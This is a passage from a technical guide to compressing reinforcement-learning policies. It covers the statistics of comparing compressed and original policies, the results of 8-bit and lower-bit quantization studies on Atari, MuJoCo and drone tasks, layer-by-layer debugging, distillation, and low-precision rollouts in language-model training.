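episodes for each version. For a fall from 74% to 60%, the two terms in the numerator are 1.30 and 0.55, and the square of their sum is 3.45. Dividing by 0.14² gives 176 episodes per version. With only 50 episodes each, the test would detect the drop about 32% of the time. Detecting a drop half as large, from 74% to 67%, would take 666 episodes per version.

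Running both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of starts needed. Suppose the original alone succeeds from 18% of the starts and the compressed version alone succeeds from 4%. The drop is still 14 points, but a test designed for paired outcomes needs about 86 starts instead of 176. All these figures apply to one policy and its compressed version, and a claim about the compression method still requires multiple seeds.

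The number of episodes must be fixed in advance. If an engineer runs 50, finds no clear difference and adds 50 more, the second look adds another chance of a false alarm and raises the error rate above 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that allows repeated looks. The evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand, and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores other than success or failure.

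### Weak baselines and selected winners

A comparison reveals little about compression if the original policy barely works. Lu and colleagues' PPO agent scores 8.33 on Hopper without compression and 92.32 with quantization-aware training. Both agents have learned almost nothing, since the uncompressed TD3 agent scores about 3,597 on the same task. Lu and colleagues also trained the quantized PPO agent separately, so its elevenfold higher score may be due to a luckier run.

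Their stronger baselines vary as well. The uncompressed SAC agent on Ant scores 4,021.96 in the quantization table and 13% less, 3,499.52, in the pruning table. For DDPG on Ant, the two baselines are 589 and 936. Lu and colleagues repeated each experiment at least ten times, but the tables give only averages, so readers cannot tell how large a loss must be to exceed the variation between runs. Their pruning rule lets a model lose up to 10% of its baseline return, which is less than the gap between the two SAC baselines.

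An engineer can check a baseline against published returns for the same algorithm and task, and against a policy that acts at random. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, a standard DQN agent did poorly on a lunar-landing task with settings taken from another environment, and did much better after retuning. Every compression method should also be applied to the same frozen, uncompressed policies.

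Choosing the best of several compressed versions by their measured returns also biases the result upward. If ten settings are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 50 points, the highest of the ten will exceed the true value by about 77 points on average, which could hide a real loss. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that handles this by rerunning the leading candidates on new seeds and reporting the new average. For a finished policy, new starting states serve the same purpose.

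### An acceptance rule fixed before testing

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that compression is harmless. If the measured change in success rate is −2 percentage points with a confidence interval from −9 to +5, a 9-point loss is still plausible. The acceptance rule should set the largest tolerable loss and require the confidence interval to exclude any larger loss.

Kresse and Lampert use a looser rule, under which a quantized policy matches FP32 if its mean return is within one standard deviation of the FP32 mean, calculated across ten seeds. A noisier baseline therefore makes the test easier to pass. With an FP32 mean of 5,000, a 15% loss passes if the standard deviation is 800, while even a 3% loss fails if it is 100.

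For a walking policy that earns about 3,000, an engineer might accept the compressed version only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The 95% interval for the mean paired difference stays above −90 points.
- The average of the worst tenth of episodes falls by no more than 150 points.
- No seed loses more than 300 points.
- The 95% interval for the change in success rate stays above −5 percentage points.

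The limits depend on the application, and strict ones take many episodes to verify. If the original succeeds 74% of the time and compression causes no loss, an unpaired comparison needs about 1,200 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of meeting the last condition. If both versions run from the same starting states and their outcomes differ on only 10% of them, about 314 starting states are enough. Failures too rare to appear in a few hundred episodes need a separate bound.

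The written rule should also specify the seeds, the starting states, the compression settings and what happens if an interval crosses its limit (for example, the original policy stays in use). Reveron-Fonseca shows one way to enforce such a rule. The final test used 64 maps that no agent had seen, and the software opened them only after the analysis was on record and would not reopen them for a different analysis.

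## Converting a trained policy to 8 bits

Post-training quantization to 8 bits is usually the first compression method to try. *Impacts of Mathematical Optimizations on Reinforcement Learning Policy Performance*, an early conference poster by Green, Vineyard and Koc, reported that optimized policies could match full-precision ones on standard Gym tasks and that the best method varied with the problem. Later results at 8 bits range from no measurable loss to complete collapse.

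### Which numbers to convert

An engineer can quantize the observation, the weights, the hidden activations and the output. Biases normally stay at 32 bits because there are few of them and the hardware adds them to a 32-bit running total. The weights take up nearly all the storage, but the observation and activations are riskier to convert because their ranges depend on what the agent encounters.

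The weights of a layer can share one range (per-tensor quantization), or each neuron or channel can have its own (per-channel quantization). Per-channel ranges need little extra memory. For example, a layer with 256 neurons and 66 kB of 8-bit weights needs 256 scales, which take 1 kB in FP32. Per-channel quantization is a sensible default wherever the device's software supports it.

The entries of an observation can't have separate scales in the same way. All the inputs to a neuron must share one scale so that it can be factored out of the sum, leaving only integer arithmetic inside. Small quantities therefore lose precision when the same observation contains large ones. Suppose one entry is a force between −100 and 100 and another is a joint angle in radians. The shared 8-bit step is 200/256 = 0.78, so every angle within 0.39 radians (about 22 degrees) of zero is rounded to zero.

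Dividing each entry by its own typical size c before quantization avoids this:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁c₁)(x₁/c₁) + (w₂c₂)(x₂/c₂)

Dividing each input by a factor and multiplying its first-layer weights by the same factor gives the inputs similar ranges without changing the layer's output in exact arithmetic. However, the weights may become harder to quantize if they end up very different in size. Training the policy on normalized observations from the start avoids both mismatched input ranges and this uneven scaling of the weights, provided that the device normalizes each observation before rounding it. Atari policies don't have this difficulty because screen pixels are already 8-bit integers.

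### Where calibration data come from

Calibration data for static ranges usually comes from episodes played by the FP32 policy. These episodes should start from many different states, because consecutive observations in one episode are nearly identical. A thousand observations from a single episode can vary far less than a thousand spread over a hundred episodes.

Even a varied calibration set can miss states that matter. If a walking policy never stumbles during calibration, the set contains no examples of the large joint velocities that occur in a stumble. The quantized policy moves slightly differently, so it may stumble, and its activations may then exceed the calibrated ranges. Clipping those activations would weaken the strong corrections the policy needs to recover.

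One remedy is to calibrate twice. The engineer quantizes the policy, runs it, adds the observations from those episodes to the calibration set and computes the ranges again. The engineer can also add observations from episodes with pushes or sensor noise. However, wider ranges make the quantization steps larger.

### QuaRL's results on games and simple control tasks

Lam and colleagues quantized trained policies from four algorithms and averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes. The table lists the FP32 return followed by the 8-bit return for A2C, DQN and PPO.

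| Task | A2C | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 379 → 350 | 214 → 78 | 400 → 368 |
| Space Invaders | 717 → 634 | 586 → 509 | 698 → 684 |
| Beam Rider | 3,087 → 2,793 | 925 → 721 | 1,655 → 1,697 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,915 → 2,045 | 1,433 → 2,024 | 1,735 → 1,845 |
| Qbert | 5,002 → 5,611 | 641 → 616 | 15,010 → 14,425 |
| Seaquest | 782 → 753 | 1,709 → 1,582 | 1,782 → 1,795 |
| Pong | 20 → 19 | 21 → 21 | 20 → 20 |
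| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 |
| Average loss | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% |

DDPG's return fell by 4.9% on average over four continuous-control tasks, mostly because of a drop from 98 to 83 on BipedalWalker. Lam and colleagues put the average loss at 2% to 5%, but that range excludes DQN.

Gains also cancel losses in these averages. DQN's 41% gain on Ms. Pac-Man offsets much of its 64% loss on Breakout, and without Ms. Pac-Man its average loss would be 15.7%. Rounding evidently changed the Ms. Pac-Man policy's behaviour a great deal, and the change happened to help, so the gain does not show that quantization is harmless.

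Versions of the study differ on what was quantized. The longest early version, *Quantized Reinforcement Learning (QuaRL)* by Krishnan, Chitlangia and colleagues, states that these tests quantized only the weights, with per-channel ranges for convolutional layers and one range for each fully connected layer. A later revision, *Quantization for Sustainable Reinforcement Learning* by Krishnan, Lam and colleagues, gives the same returns for these tasks but states that the tests quantized the activations as well. If the early description is right, the table shows only that policies tolerate 8-bit weights, not how they behave with integer arithmetic throughout.

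### Do wide weight ranges explain the losses?

Lam and colleagues attribute DQN's large losses to the spread of its weights. On Breakout, the weights ran from −2.21 to 1.31 for DQN, from −1.02 to 0.58 for PPO and from −0.79 to 0.72 for A2C. With a single range for the whole network, the 8-bit steps would be 0.014 for DQN and 0.006 for the other two. Among the DQN policies, Breakout's had the widest spread and lost 64%, Beam Rider's came next and lost 22%, and Pong's had the narrowest and lost nothing.

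The pattern fits, but it is based on five policies, and the range alone can't determine the damage. If every weight in a layer doubled, the step would double too, and each rounding error would remain the same fraction of its weight. The damage depends more on how large the largest weights are relative to typical ones. With per-channel ranges, the network's most extreme weights also set the step for only a few channels. DQN's step would be a little over twice PPO's, yet its loss on Breakout was eight times as large. Small action gaps could explain the rest of the difference, but Lam and colleagues did not measure them.

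In the early version, Krishnan and colleagues also tested three DQN policies at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. Fewer bits sometimes gave a higher score, which they call a sweet spot, but they used only ten runs per setting, so some of the higher scores may be luck.

### Three drone policies on a Raspberry Pi

For a more practical test, Lam and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of three navigation policies for a simulated drone. They timed the policies on a Raspberry Pi 3, a 35-dollar computer that stood in for a drone's on-board hardware. The policies were trained with DQN and chose among 25 combinations of speed and turning rate. Each episode had a goal and one to five obstacles at random positions in an arena 25 metres square.

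| Hidden layers | Success, FP32 | Success, 8 bits | Time per decision, FP32 | Time per decision, 8 bits | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 64 neurons | 60% | 45% | 0.147 ms | 0.124 ms | 1.18× |
| 3 × 256 neurons | 74% | 60% | 133.5 ms | 9.5 ms | 14× |
| 4,096, 512 and 1,024 neurons | 86% | 75% | 208.1 ms | 11.0 ms | 18.85× |

Each version flew 100 evaluation episodes, so the individual drops are uncertain. The average drop is more certain, at 13 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 21. Lam and colleagues suggest that the activations cause the drops, because they are hard to quantize without calibration to determine their ranges.

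The two large speedups come mostly from fitting the policies in memory. In FP32, the larger policies exceeded the Pi's roughly 900 MB of memory and had to use much slower flash storage, while the 8-bit versions fit. The weights between the middle policy's hidden layers take up only about half a megabyte in FP32, so something else, such as the input layer or the software, must have used most of the memory. The speedup for a policy that already fits in memory should be closer to that of the smallest policy.

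These losses are hard to reconcile with the study's main claim, stated in the abstract of the 2022 version, where Lam and colleagues say that policies quantized to as few as 4 or 5 bits run faster on small devices "without degrading accuracy". Every drone policy in the earlier versions lost at least 11 points at 8 bits. The claim is more defensible as a comparison between networks of different sizes, because on that hardware, quantizing a large network was better than leaving a smaller one uncompressed. The largest policy at 8 bits succeeded 75% of the time and took 11 ms per decision, while the middle policy in FP32 succeeded 74% of the time and took 133 ms.

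### Larger losses on MuJoCo

Lu and colleagues applied 8-bit quantization to five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks and found much larger losses. They ran the quantized policies in ONNX Runtime, a library for executing trained networks. The table gives the change in average return with dynamic ranges, then with static ranges.

| Task | TRPO | PPO | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +3% / −7% | −2% / −4% | +4% / −15% | −38% / −53% | −70% / −83% |
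| HumanoidStandup | −6% / −9% | +8% / +9% | 0% / +6% | 0% / +2% | −27% / −44% |
| Ant | −6% / +24% | +12% / +14% | +7% / +52% | −19% / −20% | −38% / −72% |
| Humanoid | +1% / +1% | −5% / +9% | −80% / −72% | −91% / −94% | −102% / −99% |
| Hopper | 0% / −1% | +13% / +131% | −11% / −75% | −2% / −21% | +43% / −1% |

The worst losses were on Humanoid, where, with dynamic ranges, TD3's return fell from 5,036 to 441 and SAC's from 4,287 to −85. Most TRPO and PPO results changed little, and PPO's 131% gain on Hopper was only a rise from 8 points to 19.

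Lu and colleagues also trained 8-bit policies with simulated rounding. These policies beat those produced by both kinds of post-training quantization in nine of the 25 combinations, including four of SAC's five tasks. They failed on Humanoid too, with returns of 312 for SAC and 81 for TD3.

Quantization did not reduce memory use in this study, and both post-training versions sometimes used more memory than the FP32 policy. Lu and colleagues suspect overhead in the quantization library. Energy use tended to fall only when the return collapsed, because the episodes then ended early. Energy should therefore be measured per decision rather than per episode.

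### Can calibration mismatch explain the results?

Lu and colleagues found that static ranges performed worst, and they recommend against them. They suggest that the likely cause is a mismatch between the calibration data and the states the policies encountered in use, but they did not test this by changing the calibration data.

The evidence against static ranges is weaker than the recommendation against them suggests. Static ranges gave a lower return than dynamic ones in 15 of the 25 combinations, but if each method were equally likely to do better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. For PPO, static ranges did better on four of the five tasks. However, the largest gaps favour dynamic ranges. DDPG on Hopper scored 1,260 with dynamic ranges and 349 with static ones, and SAC on Ant scored 2,475 and 1,145 respectively.

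Calibration mismatch could explain those gaps, but it can't explain the losses with dynamic ranges, because the software recomputes those ranges for every observation. TD3's fall to 441 on Humanoid must have another cause. An engineer can check for mismatch by counting how often each layer clips an activation during episodes run by the quantized policy. If clipping is rare, new calibration data are unlikely to help.

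### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. On HalfCheetah, DDPG lost 3% in Lam and colleagues' test and gained 4% in Lu and colleagues' test with dynamic ranges, while PPO changed by about 2% in both. The simulators differ; Lam and colleagues used PyBullet, an open-source alternative to MuJoCo. Every loss above 15% in Lu and colleagues' dynamic-range results involves TD3, SAC or Humanoid, none of which appear in Lam and colleagues' post-training table. The studies therefore conflict mainly over how far Lam and colleagues' result generalizes.

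TD3 and SAC policies may be more sensitive to rounding, but they also had the highest returns before quantization. On HalfCheetah, the policies that scored 978, 1,543 and 4,476 before quantization changed by 4% or less with dynamic ranges, while those that scored 8,333 and 10,460 lost 38% and 70%. A fast-running policy may depend on precise timing that a slow one doesn't need, and a policy that has learned almost nothing has little return to lose. Higher returns went with larger losses except on Hopper, but it is unclear whether the algorithm or the policy's skill causes the losses. Quantizing SAC policies saved at several points in training would help to separate the two.

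Differences in input ranges are the most plausible technical cause of the Humanoid losses, though this too is conjecture. Humanoid's observation combines 376 numbers, including positions, velocities and forces, and a shared 8-bit range could erase the small ones. Lu and colleagues do not report normalizing their observations. Kresse and Lampert provide some support from policies trained with simulated rounding. For DDPG, normalizing each input lowered the FP32 returns but raised the quantized returns to match those of FP32 policies without normalization. However, HumanoidStandup uses the same kind of observation, and DDPG and TD3 each have the same reported average return there, to two decimal places, before and after dynamic quantization. Either those policies push their motors to the limit, where small errors have no effect, or someone copied the baseline figures into the wrong column.

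Lam and colleagues' analysis makes outlier weights a plausible cause of the MuJoCo losses, but this is also conjecture because Lu and colleagues do not give weight distributions for their policies. Switching from per-tensor to per-channel ranges would be an easy test.

Humanoid falls easily, and a fall ends the episode, which fits the theory of accumulated error. But task instability can't be the whole explanation. SAC lost 70% on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early. Hopper also falls easily, yet with dynamic ranges TD3 lost only 2% there and SAC gained 43%.

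An export error may explain SAC's average of −85 on Humanoid. The task gives 5 points for every step until the robot falls, so even a policy that falls immediately should normally score above zero. Very large motor commands could produce a negative score, because the reward includes a penalty for them, and such commands could arise if the export dropped the function that limits SAC's output. This is conjecture, but the policies trained with simulated rounding also ran in ONNX Runtime, and they failed on Humanoid too. Kresse and Lampert used different software and trained with the rounding, and their SAC policies matched FP32 on Humanoid with 3-bit weights and 4-bit inputs, so eight bits are not inherently too few for the task.

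No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In *BitRL* (2026), agents that use language models as policies scored 495 on CartPole at 16 bits and 492 at 8 bits, but the paper offers little guidance for harder tasks. Kresse and Lampert also cite a 2021 study in which Gil and colleagues quantized trained policies for a real inverted pendulum. The return was largely preserved with 4-bit weights but fell substantially with 3-bit weights. None of these results settles what happened to TD3 and SAC on Humanoid.

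### Finding the layer that causes the loss

When an 8-bit policy fails its acceptance test, restoring precision one part at a time can locate the problem. Every version should run from the same starting states.

1. Export the FP32 policy without quantizing it and run it in the software that the device will use. If its return differs from the original's, fix the export first.
2. Quantize only the weights. If the return stays high, the input or the activations are to blame.
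3. Quantize everything, then restore only the input to 16 or 32 bits.
4. If that doesn't help, return the input to 8 bits and restore the first hidden layer's activations instead. Continue through the network one layer at a time, ending with the output.
5. If step 2 showed a loss, restore the weights in the same way, one layer at a time.
6. Keep the smallest set of restored parts that meets the acceptance rule, and confirm the result on new starting states.

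The input is the first thing to check because Kresse and Lampert found that it was generally the bottleneck. They varied the precision of the input, hidden layers and output separately, keeping the rest at 8 bits. Output precision mattered least, and for SAC it made a difference only at 2 bits. Their explanation is that coarse rounding at the input makes similar sensor readings indistinguishable, while later layers spread the information over many neurons. They trained their policies with rounding, so the order may differ for a policy quantized after training. It is also reasonable to check activations before weights. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies activation error during generation as the main source of loss in 4-bit reinforcement learning of language models.

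If quantizing either of two layers is enough to ruin the policy, restoring only one of them may not help. The reverse test avoids this problem by starting from the FP32 policy and quantizing one layer at a time. The engineer measures the drop in performance, then restores that layer before quantizing the next. Any layer that causes a large drop by itself needs attention.

| What restores the return | Likely cause | What to try |
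|---|---|---|
| Higher precision at the input | Entries with very different ranges | Normalize each entry, or keep the input at 16 bits |
| Higher precision in one layer's weights | A few outlier weights | Per-channel ranges |
| Dynamic instead of static ranges | Clipping outside the calibrated range | Calibrate on the quantized policy's own episodes |
| Only higher precision in many layers | Small errors that add up | Training with simulated rounding |

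Extra precision at the input takes almost no storage, because the device holds only one observation at a time. Keeping the first layer's weights in FP32 instead of 8 bits can take more. With 256 neurons in that layer, HalfCheetah's 17 inputs need 4,352 weights, which adds only 13 kB. Humanoid's 376 inputs need 96,256 weights, which adds 289 kB, more than many microcontrollers can hold. For a policy with that many inputs, a 16-bit input with 8-bit weights is the better option to try first, if the hardware supports the combination.

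## Training a policy for low precision

An engineer can train the policy with simulated rounding when small rounding errors in many layers add up to an unacceptable loss, or when the device has room for fewer than 8 bits per weight. This requires a full training run and access to the environment, so it takes far more computation and time than converting a finished network.

### Rounding the actor and leaving the critic in FP32

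Only the actor has to run on the device, so only the actor needs rounding. Kresse and Lampert train SAC and DDPG agents as follows:

1. Add simulated rounding to the actor at its input, on all its weights, after each hidden layer and before the final output. Leave the critics in FP32.
2. Set the activation ranges from a high percentile of the values in a 300-step warm-up. After that, gradient descent adjusts these ranges along with the weights. The range of each weight matrix always follows its largest absolute weight.
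3. Let the rounded actor play, and store each step in a replay buffer.
4. Draw batches of 256 stored steps and update the critics on them in the usual way.
5. Update the actor. Its rounded action goes into a critic, and the critic's gradient gives the direction in which the action should move to raise the estimated return. The straight-through estimator carries this gradient back through the rounding to the FP32 copies of the actor's weights.
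6. After training, freeze the ranges, save the weights as integers and discard the critics.

Because the quantized actor collects the training data, its activation ranges fit the states it will visit when deployed. Calibrating after training on the FP32 policy's episodes cannot guarantee that fit.

An FP32 critic probably makes training easier. If return estimates run from 0 to 500, an 8-bit critic output moves in steps of about 2, so the difference between the estimates for two similar actions can disappear. Lam and colleagues rounded the critics as well as the policies, and left higher-precision critics to future work.

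Training with rounding matters most at very low bit widths. Kresse and Lampert round a weight w to b bits with

ŵ = (s / 2ᵇ⁻¹) · clip(round(w · 2ᵇ⁻¹ / s))

where s is the largest absolute weight in the matrix, and clip keeps the integer between −2ᵇ⁻¹ and 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. At 2 bits, a weight can only be −s, −s/2, 0 or s/2. In the earlier example with five weights, s is 1.2, so −0.80, −0.05, 0.10, 0.37 and 1.20 become −0.6, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. The largest weight loses half its value, and 0.37 grows by more than half. Errors of this size would probably ruin a finished policy, but during training the other weights can compensate.

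Even with 8-bit rounding, small weight changes often leave the loss unchanged, so ordinary gradients provide little information and training needs the straight-through estimator. Le (2026), in *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, compared the loss at slightly different weights in an 8-bit network. When the weights differed by 0.00001, the loss was identical in 99.5% of comparisons, versus 1.6% for a smooth network.

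### From 5 or 6 bits down to 2 or 3

In Lam and colleagues' experiments with PPO, A2C and DDPG, returns generally held steady down to 5 or 6 bits and fell at lower bit widths. At 8 bits they found no loss, and training with rounding gave higher returns than rounding after training. For several years these experiments were the main evidence on how far training could lower the bit width.

The limit now looks like a result of the training set-up. According to Kresse and Lampert, the 2022 version of Lam and colleagues' study reports substantial losses from 4 to 5 bits for DDPG on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In Kresse and Lampert's own DDPG experiments, lowering the precision of the weights and hidden activations reduced the return only at 2 bits on HalfCheetah, and not at all on Walker2d. They say the results can be compared only roughly, because the environment versions differ and the earlier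 study's public code omits the low-bit experiments.

The earlier training runs lasted 10 million steps and introduced rounding only after 5 million, while Kresse and Lampert trained for one million steps with rounding from the start. The full-precision critics and normalized inputs may also have helped. No experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

Kresse and Lampert tested policies on Humanoid, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with ten seeds per setting and 1,000 evaluation episodes per trained policy. They lowered the precision of the input, the output and the core (the weights and hidden activations) separately, and also all at once.

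SAC policies generally matched the returns of FP32 policies down to 3 bits, even with everything rounded. The main exception was HalfCheetah, where returns fell at 5 bits and below. Rounding the input alone caused a similar fall. A 2-bit core or narrower layers also lowered returns on HalfCheetah, so this task seems to need a larger network than the others. On Humanoid, returns often varied more between seeds for quantized policies than for FP32 policies, although the spread was similar at 3 bits.

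DDPG had lower returns than SAC overall, but its quantized policies also mostly matched their FP32 baselines. On Ant, lower precision seemed to raise the return. Kresse and Lampert suggest that networks with less capacity sometimes learn better in reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

Part of the performance comes from normalizing each input, which raised even the FP32 return of SAC on Humanoid from 4,700 to 6,300. Kresse and Lampert think normalization also helps gradient descent find a good rounding range for the first layer.

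### Selecting the smallest policy that still matches

Kresse and Lampert continued with SAC because of its higher returns, and searched for the smallest matching policy in three stages:

1. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, choose the lowest core precision that matches FP32.
2. Keep that precision and reduce the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 128, 64, 32 or 16, choosing the narrowest width that matches.
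3. Keep both choices and lower the input precision as far as possible.

They start with the core because it strongly affects how much hardware the policy needs. In their design, the memory for rescaling activations between layers grows exponentially with the bit width. The table gives the selected policies and the FP32 returns, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Core bits | Input bits | FP32 return | Largest loss that still passes |
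|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6,300 ± 500 | 8% |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 | 5,000 ± 400 | 8% |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 5,100 ± 900 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11,100 ± 1,200 | 11% |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2,700 ± 700 | 26% |

Hopper has 11 inputs and 3 outputs, so a policy with two hidden layers of 16 neurons has 480 weights. At 2 bits each, these weights take 120 bytes, compared with 276 kB for a standard FP32 policy for the same task.

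The last column applies Kresse and Lampert's one-standard-deviation matching rule to these baselines. Under this rule, "matches FP32" means a loss of at most 8% on Humanoid and Walker2d, but it is a weak claim on Hopper, where a policy that averages 2,000 instead of 2,700 passes. The rule can even accept a loss that a significance test would detect. If both sets of ten policies vary equally, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.45 standard deviations, so a loss of one standard deviation is more than two standard errors.

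The search is also biased towards settings that pass by luck, because each stage keeps the smallest setting that passes. Kresse and Lampert do not report retraining the final choice with new seeds, and an engineer who follows their procedure should add that check.

Input precision is usually the bottleneck, which Kresse and Lampert attribute to rounding making different sensor readings indistinguishable. The input needs more bits when the rest of the network is very small. With 256 neurons per layer, SAC matched FP32 on Humanoid and Hopper with everything at 3 bits, but the selected 16-neuron policies needed 4 input bits on Humanoid and 6 on Hopper. An engineer should therefore choose the input precision after the width, as Kresse and Lampert did.

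### Speed and energy on a small FPGA

Kresse and Lampert then designed circuits for the selected policies on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure for one task. They used a low-end model, the Artix-7 XC7A15T, at 100 MHz. Standard-width policies with an 8-bit core did not fit on it. For comparison, they used policies with 256 neurons per layer, a 4-bit core and 8-bit inputs and outputs.

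| Task | Latency, selected | Latency, 4-bit reference | Energy per action, selected | Energy per action, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 15.4 µs | 243.3 µs | 5.1 µJ | 140 µJ |
| Walker2d | 162.2 µs | 243.3 µs | 28 µJ | 97 µJ |
| Ant | 2.3 µs | 243.3 µs | 0.89 µJ | 90 µJ |
| HalfCheetah | 243.2 µs | 243.3 µs | 80 µJ | 92 µJ |
| Hopper | 0.2 µs | 243.3 µs | 0.065 µJ | 85 µJ |

Most of the speed comes from the narrower layers. HalfCheetah's policy kept all 256 neurons, and going from 4 to 3 bits made it no faster, although it reduced the number of memory blocks from 25 to 15. Hopper's 16-neuron policy was about a thousand times faster than the reference. Part of that gain is indirect, because a small network leaves room on the chip to do more of the work in parallel.

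All five policies are fast enough for a robot that needs an action every few milliseconds. But the figures are estimates from design software, and they leave out the initial rounding of the sensor readings and the final function that limits the action. Kresse and Lampert did not run the policies on a physical robot. In simulation, the policies tolerated sensor noise at least as well as FP32 policies.

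### Copying a trained teacher

Distillation trains a small student network to copy the outputs of a larger, trained teacher network. *Quantization-aware Policy Distillation (QPD)* (Avé, Mets and colleagues, 2022) combines distillation with quantization. The student does not have to learn good behaviour by trial and error, so training resembles ordinary supervised learning and is usually more stable.

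The teacher plays the game and fills a memory with 540,000 observations and its own outputs for each one. The student then minimizes the difference between the two networks' action probabilities:

loss = Σ p_teacher · ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The method divides the teacher's output scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. If two actions score 5 and 2, their probabilities are 95% and 5% at τ = 1, but 73% and 27% at τ = 3. Avé and colleagues use τ = 3 for A2C and PPO teachers, so that the student also learns which alternatives are reasonable. DQN values tend to lie close together, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the differences.

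The student first learns to copy the teacher in FP32. Its weights are then rounded to 8 bits, and it continues to copy the teacher with simulated rounding. With A2C and PPO teachers, the student also learns to predict the critic's value estimates. This raised the average return by 7%, and the critic's output layer can be removed afterwards.

Avé and colleagues tested students of seven sizes on Breakout, with five runs per setting. The best 8-bit students of the A2C and PPO teachers averaged 426 and 431, about the same as the best 32-bit students. The best DQN student averaged 370 at 8 bits and 371 at 32 bits. The smallest students had 35,796 weights, 1/47 as many as the teacher, and were more sensitive to rounding. With the A2C and PPO teachers, they averaged 387 and 398 at 32 bits but 327 and 361 at 8 bits.

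Using more weights at lower precision can work better than using fewer weights at higher precision. A student with 111,540 weights took 112 kB at 8 bits and earned a higher return than the smallest student, which took 143 kB at 32 bits.

The paper's claim that a policy can shrink to 0.5% of its size without any loss is too strong. The smallest 8-bit student is that size, and its DQN version averaged 322, less than its teacher. Comparisons with the A2C teacher also favour the students, because the published teacher had deteriorated late in training and averaged only 248. A medium-sized 8-bit student scored 412, or 66% more, but a retrained A2C teacher scored 342, which would cut the gain to 20%. All the results come from one game, and Avé and colleagues took each student's best result from up to 600 evaluations of 50 episodes, which biases the scores upward.

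Starting with a full-precision student was essential. When Avé and colleagues trained an 8-bit student from random weights, its best average return was 1.66, barely above a random agent's 1.4. Kresse and Lampert trained from random weights at 2 and 3 bits without this problem, so low precision alone cannot explain the failure. Avé and colleagues' method rescales the weights so that the largest becomes 1, which could disrupt a network with small random weights, but they did not test simpler rounding.

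Distillation is useful when a good policy already exists and retraining it would take a lot of time or compute. As in other imitation learning, the student is trained only on states that the teacher visits, so it must be evaluated in episodes where it chooses the actions itself.

### ActorQ: 8-bit actors for an FP32 learner

Low precision can also speed up training when the finished policy stays in FP32. In large training systems, several copies of the policy, called actors, play in parallel while one learner updates the networks. The actors are often the slow part. Lam and colleagues' method, ActorQ, uses 8-bit actors and keeps all the learner's calculations in FP32. A separate program rounds the learner's latest weights and sends them to the actors at regular intervals.

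Lam and colleagues tested it with one learner on a GPU and four actors on CPU cores. They used DQN and D4PG, a distributed relative of DDPG, and measured how long the learner's policy took to reach 95% of the top FP32 score. Across 11 tasks, 8-bit actors shortened this time by a factor of 1.5 to 5.4. The table shows five of these tasks.

| Task | Time with FP32 actors | Time with 8-bit actors | Speedup, 8 bits | Speedup, 16 bits |
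|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Walk | 300 min | 104 min | 2.89× | 0.94× |
| Humanoid Stand | 233 min | 155 min | 1.51× | 0.97× |
| Cheetah Run | 42 min | 15 min | 2.82× | 0.84× |
| Cartpole Balance | 15 min | 5 min | 3.12× | 3.06× |
| Acrobot | 15 min | 3 min | 5.41× | 0.79× |

The largest speedups are probably partly due to chance. On Acrobot, 16-bit actors were slower than FP32 ones while 8-bit actors were more than five times faster, a pattern that faster arithmetic alone can hardly explain. Learning speed also varies between runs, and some results average as few as three runs. Lam and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may help exploration. Part of the slowdown at 16 bits came from the time actors took to load new weights, especially on the Humanoid tasks, which needed updates every 100 steps instead of every 1,000.

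*Quantization for Fast and Environmentally Sustainable Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnan and Faust, 2022) reports that ActorQ also cut the carbon emissions of training by a factor of 1.9 to 3.8. The trained policy is still FP32, however, so an engineer who needs a small one has to compress it afterwards.

DQN and D4PG suit this arrangement because they learn from a replay buffer, which already contains experience from older versions of the policy. Collecting experience with a rounded policy adds little to the existing mismatch between the stored experience and the current policy. PPO and similar algorithms assume that the policy being trained, or a very recent copy, chose the actions, so they tolerate such differences less well.

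### Low-precision rollouts for language models

Reinforcement learning of language models now divides the work in the same way. The policy is the language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete response. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating responses, known as the rollout, takes more than 70% of training time when responses are long. Many systems therefore generate responses in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and update the model in BF16, a 16-bit one.

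The rollout policy and the trained policy then assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the differences accumulate. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total error over a response has a standard deviation of 0.63 after 4,000 tokens and 1.26 after 16,000. At one standard deviation, the two policies' probabilities for the longer response differ by a factor of 3.5.

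Xi and colleagues found the corresponding pattern when they trained Qwen language models on mathematics problems. FP8 rollouts kept up with BF16 for responses below about 4,000 tokens but fell behind at 8,000. At 16,000, accuracy collapsed after only 20 training steps. Difficulty also mattered, as a model that already had strong reasoning skills trained normally, while a base model without them soon fell behind.

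*QaRL* (2026) traces the instability to "error tokens", the repetitive or garbled text that low-precision models can produce late in long responses. The trained policy assigns these tokens very low probabilities, so the ratio between the two policies' probabilities becomes extreme and distorts the update.

A common remedy reweights each token by that ratio:

w = p_trained / p_rollout

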